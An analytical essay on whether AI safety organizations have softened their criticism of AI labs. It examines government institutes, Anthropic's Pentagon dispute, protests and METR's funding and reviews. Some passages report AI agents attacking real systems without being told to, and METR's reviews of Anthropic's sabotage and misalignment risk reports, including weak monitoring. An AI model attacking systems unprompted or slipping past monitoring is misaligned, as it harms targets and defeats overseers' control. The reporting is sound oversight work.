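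This went further than the British change. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, but its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and defending American companies against foreign regulation. That September it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be correct, but the centre's new instructions also encouraged findings of this kind. Publishing an equally detailed criticism of an American lab would be a tougher test of its independence.

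Failure-First, a small AI safety research project, describes the change as a move from general public safety to national security. As Dryzek and his colleagues would have predicted, the parts of the safety agenda that helped the state defend itself survived a hostile change of government, while those that looked like regulation did not.

This change is harder to call mission drift, because an elected government is entitled to redirect its own agency, and nobody at the institute had to give up its aim in exchange for money or access. But the result for the movement was much the same: staff who had joined to prevent catastrophes now worked for an organization with different priorities, and for many of them the best-paid alternative was an AI lab.

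Secrecy is another problem. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating what frontier models can do but decided not to publish it. There can be good reasons to hide the details of a test for weapons knowledge, but if the standard is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have applied it equally to every company or relaxed it for one they need. A month after the announcement, the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argued that frontier AI was exposing the limits of American testing and of how the country governs new risks.

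### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Governments are also customers of AI companies, and can ask them to give up their principles. By mid-2025 Anthropic had a two-year contract with the US Department of Defense, reportedly worth up to $200 million. It also supplied its Claude models to all three branches of government, and reached defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir. It did not allow these customers to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

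In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic sign a document letting it use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused. According to Failure-First, the Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract, invoke the Defense Production Act (a law that lets the government direct private industry), and declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries. The administration then ordered federal agencies to stop doing business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

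The Pentagon has a respectable argument for its position. Voters elect the government, not Anthropic, to decide which lawful weapons and methods to use. A company that can veto military policy through its terms of service has a kind of power that people in AI safety often warn about. Anthropic could reply that a seller may refuse to supply a product for uses it considers unsafe, and that the law on AI surveillance has not kept up with what the models can do. Both arguments seem partly right. Anthropic's refusal is easier to defend than the wider idea that companies should set these limits permanently.

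The dispute is some of the better evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for a principle. But in the same week that it refused the US government, the company gave way to competition and released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which withdrew its promise to pause. One explanation is that refusing put less at risk. The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size, whereas a long pause could have ended its place at the frontier. The supply-chain label was more dangerous than losing the contract, since it could have frightened away customers who also sell to the military.

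Anthropic survived its refusal and went public nine months later, but it had thousands of other customers. A nonprofit that gets most of its budget from one agency can't refuse the government as safely, because it has no other funder to replace that agency.

The refusal may have changed Anthropic's conduct more than the military's. Failure-First concludes that when one lab enforces its limits, a competitor with looser ones takes the business. This follows only if OpenAI's contract allowed uses that Anthropic's had forbidden, and Failure-First does not give the terms of OpenAI's contract. But the Pentagon clearly had another supplier ready. In the nonprofit studies, mutual dependence protected organizations that criticized officials, and Anthropic lost most of that protection once OpenAI offered to take its place.

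Failure-First also points out that the US government now pays AI companies, wants fewer restrictions on its own use of their models, and regulates them. An agency in that position might overlook a safety problem in a model the military relies on, or be harsher on a company that has annoyed it. Either would make official findings about a lab less trustworthy, and a reader could not tell from the findings alone which had happened.

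### The case for lasting institutions

Despite these risks, some researchers think the movement should put much more effort into government. Stephen Casper argued in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (March 2025) that the field wrongly imagines a single moment when humanity either succeeds or fails. He thinks that powerful AI will probably spread, as earlier technologies did, and that some of the people who control it will be reckless or malicious.

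Alignment would then be useful but far from enough, because it would keep people safe only if everyone in control of AI was responsible and the combined effects of many systems caused no disaster. Casper compares AI to nuclear weapons, which are dangerous because they reliably do what their owners want. He wants the movement to build governments' expertise, make companies more open and accountable, and prepare for disasters. He also thinks it suits the labs to describe the danger as a technical problem that they themselves will solve.

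Readers on the Alignment Forum objected that hardly anyone in the field thinks alignment is enough. One compared alignment to the strictest safety equipment for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and argued that such equipment is worth inventing even though some laboratories don't use it. Another thought the institutional problem would last a few decades at most, because machines much more intelligent than people would either solve such problems or end people's involvement in them.

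Casper replied that the world was more likely than not already good enough at alignment. That claim has held up poorly. The British institute, with which he has worked, now says that alignment is unsolved, and in 2026 AI agents from several organizations attacked real systems without being told to. But his case for lasting institutions doesn't depend on this claim. If models are becoming harder to monitor, somebody has to keep checking them, and a company under pressure to release its next model seems a poor choice for that job.

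His argument depends on institutions lasting, and the American institute kept its original name and purpose for less than two years. A body that Congress had established, with its own budget and a fixed term for its director, would have been harder to redirect, but also harder to correct if its founders had misjudged the risks.

### A safety bureaucracy

Brian Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, worried in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* about what such institutions would leave out. He wrote it in the month when Britain and the United States announced their institutes. Chen argued that politicians liked the phrase "safe AI" because it united people who feared extinction with people who objected to surveillance and bad working conditions. But he thought it could reduce both groups' demands to audits and reporting rules. Officials would check whether a system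 was safe, and nobody would ask whether a company should be collecting so much data or weakening its workers' bargaining power.

Chen's warning comes from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration presented protection from white mobs as a "right to safety" from lawless violence. In Murakawa's account, this made lawful state violence seem more legitimate, and reformers ended up modernizing the police instead of reducing violence. The prison system then grew enormously.

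Part of Chen's prediction came true. The institutes test for weapons knowledge, hacking and loss of control, and they leave the companies' business models alone. But the broad alliance he feared did not last long enough to entrench much. Britain dropped bias from its institute's work, and the US government rescinded an executive order that covered housing and employment as well as frontier models. His argument would also be stronger with an example of a law on data or labour that failed because politicians had chosen safety testing instead. Without one, it is just as likely that governments would have left those business models alone regardless.

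Conservative critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that safety experts are taking over the state. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares these experts to the researchers who advised governments and social media companies on disinformation. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, objects especially to proposed laws that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. It says the people who define the danger would then become its official judges and influence what AI systems may tell the public.

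Its evidence is mostly about connections. One of its main examples is a researcher who in 2021 suggested ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's posts without banning him. Two years later he joined a committee that advised OpenAI on ten grants of $100,000 each. This shows that people move between the two fields, but advising a company on small grants is very different from controlling a government.

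Events in Washington also count against the idea that safety experts had captured the state, since they lost their reporting rules and their institute's name within five months of an inauguration. Leicht thought early in 2025 that safety advocates had too little political power, because politicians no longer saw them as neutral and voters did not yet rank AI among their main concerns. The surge of public alarm and campaign money in 2026 has since given them more power.

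The conservative complaint would have more force if Congress required labs to admit evaluators. A handful of organizations might then be able to delay a trillion-dollar company's product, and voters could not remove those organizations. Rules on who appoints the evaluators, what they must publish and how a company can appeal would answer that objection better than assurances that the experts are neutral.

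## Whether public criticism and research have softened

Grants, jobs and access to officials give people in AI safety reasons to criticize the labs less, though they do not always act on them. The question is whether they have kept a critical stance, meaning that they are still able and willing to publish findings or demands that would hurt a funder, employer or partner. Researchers cannot count the reports an institute chose not to write, so they have to rely on what people say in public.

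### Four imperfect measures

| Measure | Sign of softening | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Demands over time | A group asks for less than it used to | It may want the same thing and ask for what it can get |
| Signatures | Established groups stop signing critical statements | Organizers choose the wording, and some groups never sign anything |
| Research topics | Fewer papers on harms that embarrass the authors' employer | A topic reveals little about the findings, and unpublished work is invisible |
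| Independent ratings | Raters score the labs more kindly | Scores also change when the labs or the method change |

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. In July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible. Mostly outsiders signed the first letter and lab employees signed the second, so the weaker demand does not necessarily mean that critics have retreated.

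In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement contained no demands on the labs, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed it. In November 2026 the center led a public attack on Anthropic, Amodei's company.

Signatures understate criticism when people think signing is risky. Even though Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names.

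Ratings depend on what the rater values. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a July report that also criticized companies for taking on military work they had once prohibited. The French company Mistral objected that the report's approach penalizes developers who release their models openly and let customers add their own safety controls. Harsher scores may also reflect worse behavior by companies rather than a more critical rater. A rater could separate the two by scoring a company's old policies with the new method.

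### What company researchers publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on research topics. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. If a paper came from several institutions, each got a share of the credit.

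Safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%), but the companies' work increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Universities had come to do almost all the research on ethics and bias.

The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to problems that appear once people use a product, such as misinformation, medical use, persuasion and factual errors. Among all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety, only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers contained such words, a small difference.

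By the study's counts, about 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers mention misinformation, while 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers mention hallucinations and other errors. Errors annoy paying customers, so a company has a commercial reason to study them, while a paper on how its chatbot spreads misinformation mainly helps its critics. However, the company figures rest on just 8 papers for misinformation and 24 for errors, and a keyword search misses any paper that uses other words.

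Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an ideology focused on existential risk. Only the commercial incentives would make this mission drift. People who joined a lab to prevent a catastrophe would study alignment and dangerous capabilities anyway, and they would say the companies' researchers have kept to the original aim. A paper's topic is also an unreliable guide to how critical it is, since an alignment paper can show that the employer's own model deceives people and a paper on bias can be harmless to the company.

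The study's evidence on secrecy is more worrying. The number of public papers seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have held work back for competitive reasons. A lab that publishes less can leave out awkward results without anyone noticing. Company papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers, so the questions companies choose to publish on probably influence what everyone else studies.

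### Safety papers that cost nothing

A lab can also publish a lot of safety research without criticizing itself. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on tests of general ability. On many of the safety benchmarks, more capable models scored higher, so a lab could report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. Ren and his colleagues urged the field to use measures that do not rise automatically with capability.

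Some later research meets that standard. Newer models did worse on several measures in the British institute's December 2026 monitoring tests, so no lab could present its latest release as an improvement.

But researchers still disagree about what to measure. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Several interviewees, including technical ones, complained that the field reduces complicated harms to a single score. Technical researchers also tended to put less value on studies of real people, which might reveal harms that a benchmark misses. The main obstacles to such studies were time, money and finding participants. Researchers therefore seem to avoid them more for convenience than out of fear of an employer, but 71% of the sample worked in academia, so the survey reveals little about the labs.

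### The gap between safety and ethics research

AI ethics researchers study harms such as bias and have long criticized companies for what they are already doing. Safety researchers who never work with them will hear less of that criticism. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two groups are using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% of the papers matched only their safety keywords, 46% only their ethics keywords and 9% both, and 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field.

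The divide is real, but this figure overstates it. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller also found that chains of up to five co-author links connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random. They warn that the connection between the two camps depends on a few well-connected authors, because the top 1% are on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure is 53% with random labels, so this mostly reflects how researchers collaborate in general.

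The study pools six years of papers and does not measure how critical each one is, so it cannot show whether criticism has softened. The two camps also have a long-standing disagreement that has little to do with money. Many ethics researchers think that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI already harms, and many engineers find the ethics researchers' recommendations too vague to implement.

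Critics outside the safety movement have continued to speak out. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that Anthropic had focused too much on distant catastrophes since its first safety policy. She called the February 2026 revision "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business".

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, people from both camps signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence attack on the company announced in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories point out that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI even though it warns that this technology could concentrate power and escape human control. They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges"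 and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", that it is recklessly trying to gain power and excusing this as being for everyone's benefit, and that people should refuse to go along with it.

The website listed 92 people, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three Fields medallists, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. About twenty worked for AI safety groups, among them Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, MIRI's president Nate Soares, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Rumman Chowdhury, a well-known figure in AI ethics, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed.

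Geoffrey Irving also signed, under the name of his new nonprofit. His signature is decent evidence that he was still willing to criticize Anthropic after his years as chief scientist of the British institute, which depends on the company for access. But he had already left that post, and a serving official might not have been free to sign.

The coalition could be this broad partly because the statement contains no demand for a law, pause or safeguard. Verdon and Soares would have been very unlikely to agree on one. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". The signatures therefore show that many prominent people distrust Anthropic, but not that they want stricter limits on AI.

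The Center for AI Safety made three charges against Anthropic. It said the company warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, which fits Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1. It said the company dropped its unilateral promise to pause, which is true. It also said the company lobbied to weaken safety bills, which fits Anthropic's record on SB 1047 but leaves out its support for SB 53. The record does not establish whether the company lobbied out of self-interest.

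Anthropic says on its website that self-improving AI is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", as quoted in KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). In September, City AM reported, the company replied to Jacob Coxon that it had always been open about the risks. This does not answer the signatories, who object that the company is going ahead despite the danger it admits, not that it is hiding the danger.

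### The groups that did not sign

Hendrycks has also claimed that other groups agreed with the statement but would not sign it because they feared for their relationships or funding. He did not name them. If he is right, the public list of signatories understates how critical the movement is, and groups are censoring themselves as critics of Anthropic's money predict.

The claim is weak evidence, however. Hendrycks's organization led the campaign, so he has a reason to overstate its support, and outsiders do not know how many groups he means. A group that thought the wording unfair might also say "We agree, but we can't risk it" to turn down a colleague politely and avoid an argument. Even if the groups' fear was sincere, it would not show that any funder would have punished them for signing.

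Some groups with similar ties did sign. The Center for AI Safety and MIRI have both received large sums from Open Philanthropy. Either may depend less on that money now, so it would be more useful to compare groups' current budgets.

Nobody on the list gave an affiliation with METR, Redwood Research, Epoch AI or the Centre for the Governance of AI. It would be unfair to assume that Hendrycks meant these groups. An organization that reviews Anthropic's safety claims has a good reason not to sign an overall judgment of the company. Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI had also publicly accepted most of the reasoning behind the weaker safety policy.

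Dated messages from groups explaining why they refused would help confirm the claim. The organizers could also verify anonymous signatures from organizations and publish the number. The best test would be an anonymous survey that showed every group the same text, with Anthropic's name in half the copies and OpenAI's in the other half. If groups with a lot of Anthropic-linked money agreed with both versions in private but publicly criticized only OpenAI, fear of losing that money would be the most likely explanation.

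### Campaigners and protesters

The groups that campaign openly differ in their methods. ControlAI lobbies legislators, PauseAI organizes lawful protests, and members of Stop AI break the law and accept arrest. Leaders of ControlAI and PauseAI signed the statement. Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, singles out Anthropic, which many people consider the most careful company. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she calls it "the most insidious AI company" because it has popularized the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it.

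MIRI has changed the most. In its early years it explained the danger of AI to the public. It then focused on technical research, and its leaders came to see mass persuasion as a distraction. In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and Soares spoke at a protest the next month.

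On the day of Anthropic's share offering, Soares argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence because others will build it anyway has an even greater duty to change that situation. He complained that when a television interviewer asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei talked about Coxon's resignation instead.

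The Weber-Michels model predicts that the oldest organization in a movement will be among the most cautious, but MIRI has done the opposite. Its staff had held the same doctrine for years, so its history better fits Zald and Ash's view that exclusive groups keep their goals longer.

*S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that Stop AI's supporters blocked the front doors of Anthropic's headquarters during a protest on November 19, and that police arrested at least four people, including the group's co-founder Guido Reichstadter. By December 2, Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike at the same building. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes his strike as an exception in a movement whose members warn of the apocalypse but are mostly not open to drastic measures.

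Transformer estimated that the March protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. One of its demands was that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else did. By November, some protesters wanted an outright ban on self-improving AI, but the crowd was about the same size, at more than 100 people, despite the surge of public alarm in between.

Violence has sharpened the divisions. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, because of clips in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. Rejecting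 talk of arson doesn't mean a group has weakened its stance, and Sherman's name later appeared on the center's statement against Anthropic.

### Do radicals help moderates?

Protesters might still strengthen the quieter groups. According to the sociologist Herbert Haines, radicals can provoke a backlash that hurts everyone in their movement, or they can create a threat that makes its moderates look like the people to deal with. The University of Wisconsin–Madison slides summarize his 1984 study of money given to Black organizations, from the Urban League to the militant student group SNCC. Between 1950 and 1970, funding rose for the movement as a whole and for the moderates in particular. Haines concluded that militancy had increased the funding.

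Haines's explanation is plausible, but a rise over two decades has many possible causes. The movement was also winning in the courts and in Congress during those years, and donors like to support causes that are succeeding. The totals don't distinguish between these two explanations.

Much of the money in AI safety came too early for protests to explain it. Coefficient approved its large grant to Redwood in November 2025, and Anthropic had given $20 million to an advocacy group by the following March, when a protest in San Francisco drew only a small crowd. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are a likelier cause of later donations than a few hundred protesters.

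The effect could appear after spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees will be free to donate shares. An employee who dislikes hearing their company called insidious might give to a quiet research institute instead of PauseAI. Moderate groups would then gain money because radical groups exist, as Haines found, but the movement as a whole would become more moderate. More money for moderate groups is therefore not a sign of stronger criticism. Comparing donations just before and after a large protest would be a first test of this effect.

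### The case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht thinks campaigners are more likely to damage the cause. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argued that a mass movement would itself drift. Few people will march about losing control of AI, so organizers have to appeal to worries about jobs, the environment or big business, and those causes may take over. Useful demands also change with the technology. A campaign built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would be unworkable now, but supporters tend to see a change of demand as betrayal. AI safety campaigners can't point to a measured fall in extinction risk when they change tactics, as road safety campaigners can with falling deaths.

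He also fears that money from wealthy safety donors could discredit the public support that already exists. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because politicians believed the public opposition to the ban was genuine. If those donors had paid to organize that opposition, critics could have dismissed it as fake. Leicht accepts that radicals often help moderates in other movements, but only if the public can clearly tell them apart. He thinks it could not do so if protest groups and policy institutes shared funders. He therefore wants funders to keep their distance from movement-building and to support narrower groups, such as the youth organization Encode.

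A funder who took this advice would leave protest groups short of money without any wish to protect Anthropic.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied in Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that people who organize in large numbers will influence the result. If safety advocates stay out of politics, lawmakers will leave out their concerns. Existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so safety advocates may need allies to get it into a bill.

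Events since then have weakened part of Leicht's case. Seven months after the attack on Altman's house, Nobel laureates signed the same statement as PauseAI's leaders, so his fear that protesters would discredit everyone else looks overstated. Campaigners also now have a simple demand, a ban on self-improving AI, though it could become as outdated as a demand to pause at GPT-4.

His worry about other causes looks sounder. On the day of the share offering, climate, socialist and community groups held their own protest outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York (Hendrix, 2026, *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*). Some signs read "Freeze AI" and others "Stop Tech Oligarchs". *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) describes complaints about pension savings, surveillance and military use. These groups had not taken over the safety protest in San Francisco,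 but a politician who wanted to please them could regulate pension funds without regulating the training of AI models.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also put pressure on critics directly. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode and the watchdog group the Midas Project. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of the opposition. A company in a lawsuit may legitimately ask who is paying its opponents, but responding to a subpoena can be a serious expense for a nonprofit with few staff.

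TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that OpenAI meant its subpoenas to "silence critics, to intimidate them" and to deter other nonprofits. His own group had not received one. He added that a conspiracy led by Musk is less plausible because much of the AI safety community is quite critical of Musk's company xAI. Joshua Achiam, then head of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, wrote of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great", possibly risking his whole career.

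The subpoenas do not seem to have silenced the groups that received them. Encode's Nathan Calvin later published his list of complaints about Anthropic in 2026, and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, signed the statement against it. Neither case shows how freely they now criticize OpenAI, and there would be no record of any groups that OpenAI scared off before they said anything. But people can see open pressure and object to it, a drawback for the company that a funder's silence does not have.

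### Weaker, or from different people?

Public criticism of the labs as a whole grew in 2026, and its main target changed. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had largely escaped the public rebukes that departing researchers aimed at OpenAI until Coxon resigned. Earlier exceptions appeared on the movement's own forum, where *What could be more topical on the EAF* argued that fundraising and competition drove Anthropic's decisions more than its safety rules did. But an individual's post carries much less risk than an attack by an organization that needs grants, and by November organizations were attacking too.

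The harshest criticism now comes mainly from campaign groups, former employees, academics and people outside the movement. Groups that work closely with the labs more often publish findings without making demands. They may have stopped criticizing the labs publicly to protect their access and income, or they may always have seen their job as testing and advising. METR and Redwood are too young to have had an earlier, outspoken period to compare with the present, so the public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

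This division of labour has a drawback even if nobody is afraid. People who test unreleased models know things that protesters do not, and a demand is more persuasive from someone who has seen the evidence. Former insiders such as Coxon and Irving can partly make up for this, but their knowledge goes out of date with each new model.

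## Evaluators that refuse company money

An evaluator is an organization that tests AI models or reviews a company's claims about their safety. It can examine an unreleased model only if the company gives it access. METR, the best-known evaluator, tries to stay independent by refusing money from AI companies.

A lab can influence an evaluator by funding it, deciding what it sees, choosing the questions, blocking publication, or offering its staff their next jobs. Protection against one of these does little to protect against the others. An evaluator with a large endowment could still lose its access after a harsh report. One funded entirely by a lab might be quite hard to influence if a regulator had chosen it and the lab could not dismiss it.

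### Who pays METR

METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its first large sum came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. Its listed funders now include foundations such as Pew and Packard, pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, roughly twice Redwood Research's large grant.

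METR's rule on gifts from lab employees has become stricter. In 2025 its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to such gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. By the autumn of 2026, METR's *Why donate?* said that it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" cover gifts made through a donor-advised fund, which legally come from the fund, not the employee.

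The donation page gives no reason for the ban, but several are plausible. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy required outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. The coming share offering meant that a few employees might soon be able to pay for all of METR's work. METR has also just raised $71 million, so it can afford to turn gifts away. The ban was a real sacrifice if METR adopted it before raising that money, but a much smaller one if it did so afterwards.

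The ban applies to employees of the labs but not to their investors. METR accepts grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, although the fund's backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. It also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares in 2024. METR answers critics of such ties by saying that it relies on many donors, reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Having many donors is the stronger protection, because a funder who supplies a tenth of the budget can do far less damage by leaving than one who supplies most of it. But METR's list names donors without giving amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how evenly the money is spread. METR's confidentiality policy, which has six levels from public to "internally siloed", also covers funding and relationships with labs (METR, 2026).

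METR also uses a lot of free tokens, the units of text for which labs charge their customers. Some labs have let METR use their models for free even when it was not evaluating them. METR could probably pay for public models if it had to, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records.

### Access, questions and staff

In 2024 METR corrected people who thought it was auditing the labs, explaining that it had only tried out informal procedures with them and had no formal agreements on access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had since given six METR employees equipment, desks and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic provides this voluntarily and could withdraw it.

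Voluntary access affects which companies METR writes about. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, its list of updates includes seven assessments of Anthropic or its models, three of OpenAI, and none devoted to Google or Meta. Google and Meta did join Anthropic and OpenAI in an exercise that METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes as a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the labs. A reader who counted published criticisms might conclude that Anthropic is the most dangerous lab, when it may only give METR access more often than the others do. Other labs could conclude that it is safer to refuse access.

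Labs have also set most of the questions. When METR reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, the company has already chosen the claims and the evidence. After its first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR conceded that it had taken many of the company's answers on trust and that a developer could have gamed the process.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should pick their own questions, as scientists do, rather than start by checking companies' claims, because most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra works at METR and used to help choose AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy. She wants investigators to publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other researchers can judge the evaluators too. This would make it harder for a lab to get away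 with hiring a friendly one.

METR competes with the labs for the same people, and its high salaries make a lab job less tempting. Many of its staff know people at the labs. Barnes used to work at OpenAI. When she left, she signed its agreement not to criticize the company, and she later sold all of her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some staff have "strong social ties" to lab employees and that METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees.

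Gyges, a blogger, answers the question in that title with a flat no. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would fail a similar test. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The last point is right, because METR cannot delay a release and can check Anthropic only by publishing. The point about friendships is harder to act on, because the field is so small that a strict rule would exclude many of the people who understand the models. A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit. American law, for instance, bars senior bank examiners from taking a job at a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator.

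### What METR published about Anthropic

METR's reviews test these worries better than its rules do, because they show how it acted when it had unwelcome findings. In the first half of 2026 it examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) stated, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic prepared changes to its report, and METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed, so readers could see what METR had thought before Anthropic responded.

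Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models up to July 15, raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

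The evaluators had read the internal version of the report, and they told the public that examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public could not have worked this out on its own.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company redacted nothing, and its comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a veto makes any set of published reviews hard to interpret, because METR might not have been free to say so if a lab had blocked a less favorable one.

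METR published two more documents about Anthropic on November 5, thirteen days before the company priced its shares. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The disagreement was about the threshold in version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy, a twofold speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the company told the public with what it told METR. In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".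 METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was accurate, and Anthropic's best estimate was below the threshold. But investors and lawmakers who read only that version would have thought the threshold was further away than the company did. An evaluator afraid of losing its desks at Anthropic could easily have left this out.

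The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that an evaluator with access to a company's evidence may still be unable to publish it. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that the redactions mattered, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

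The review that Anthropic could have vetoed was published uncut, while the one written with far more access lost much of its evidence. The simplest explanation is that METR had seen many more secrets by November. The pilot report on four labs fits this explanation, since METR found that the redactions there, with a few exceptions it noted, removed nothing important to its conclusions.

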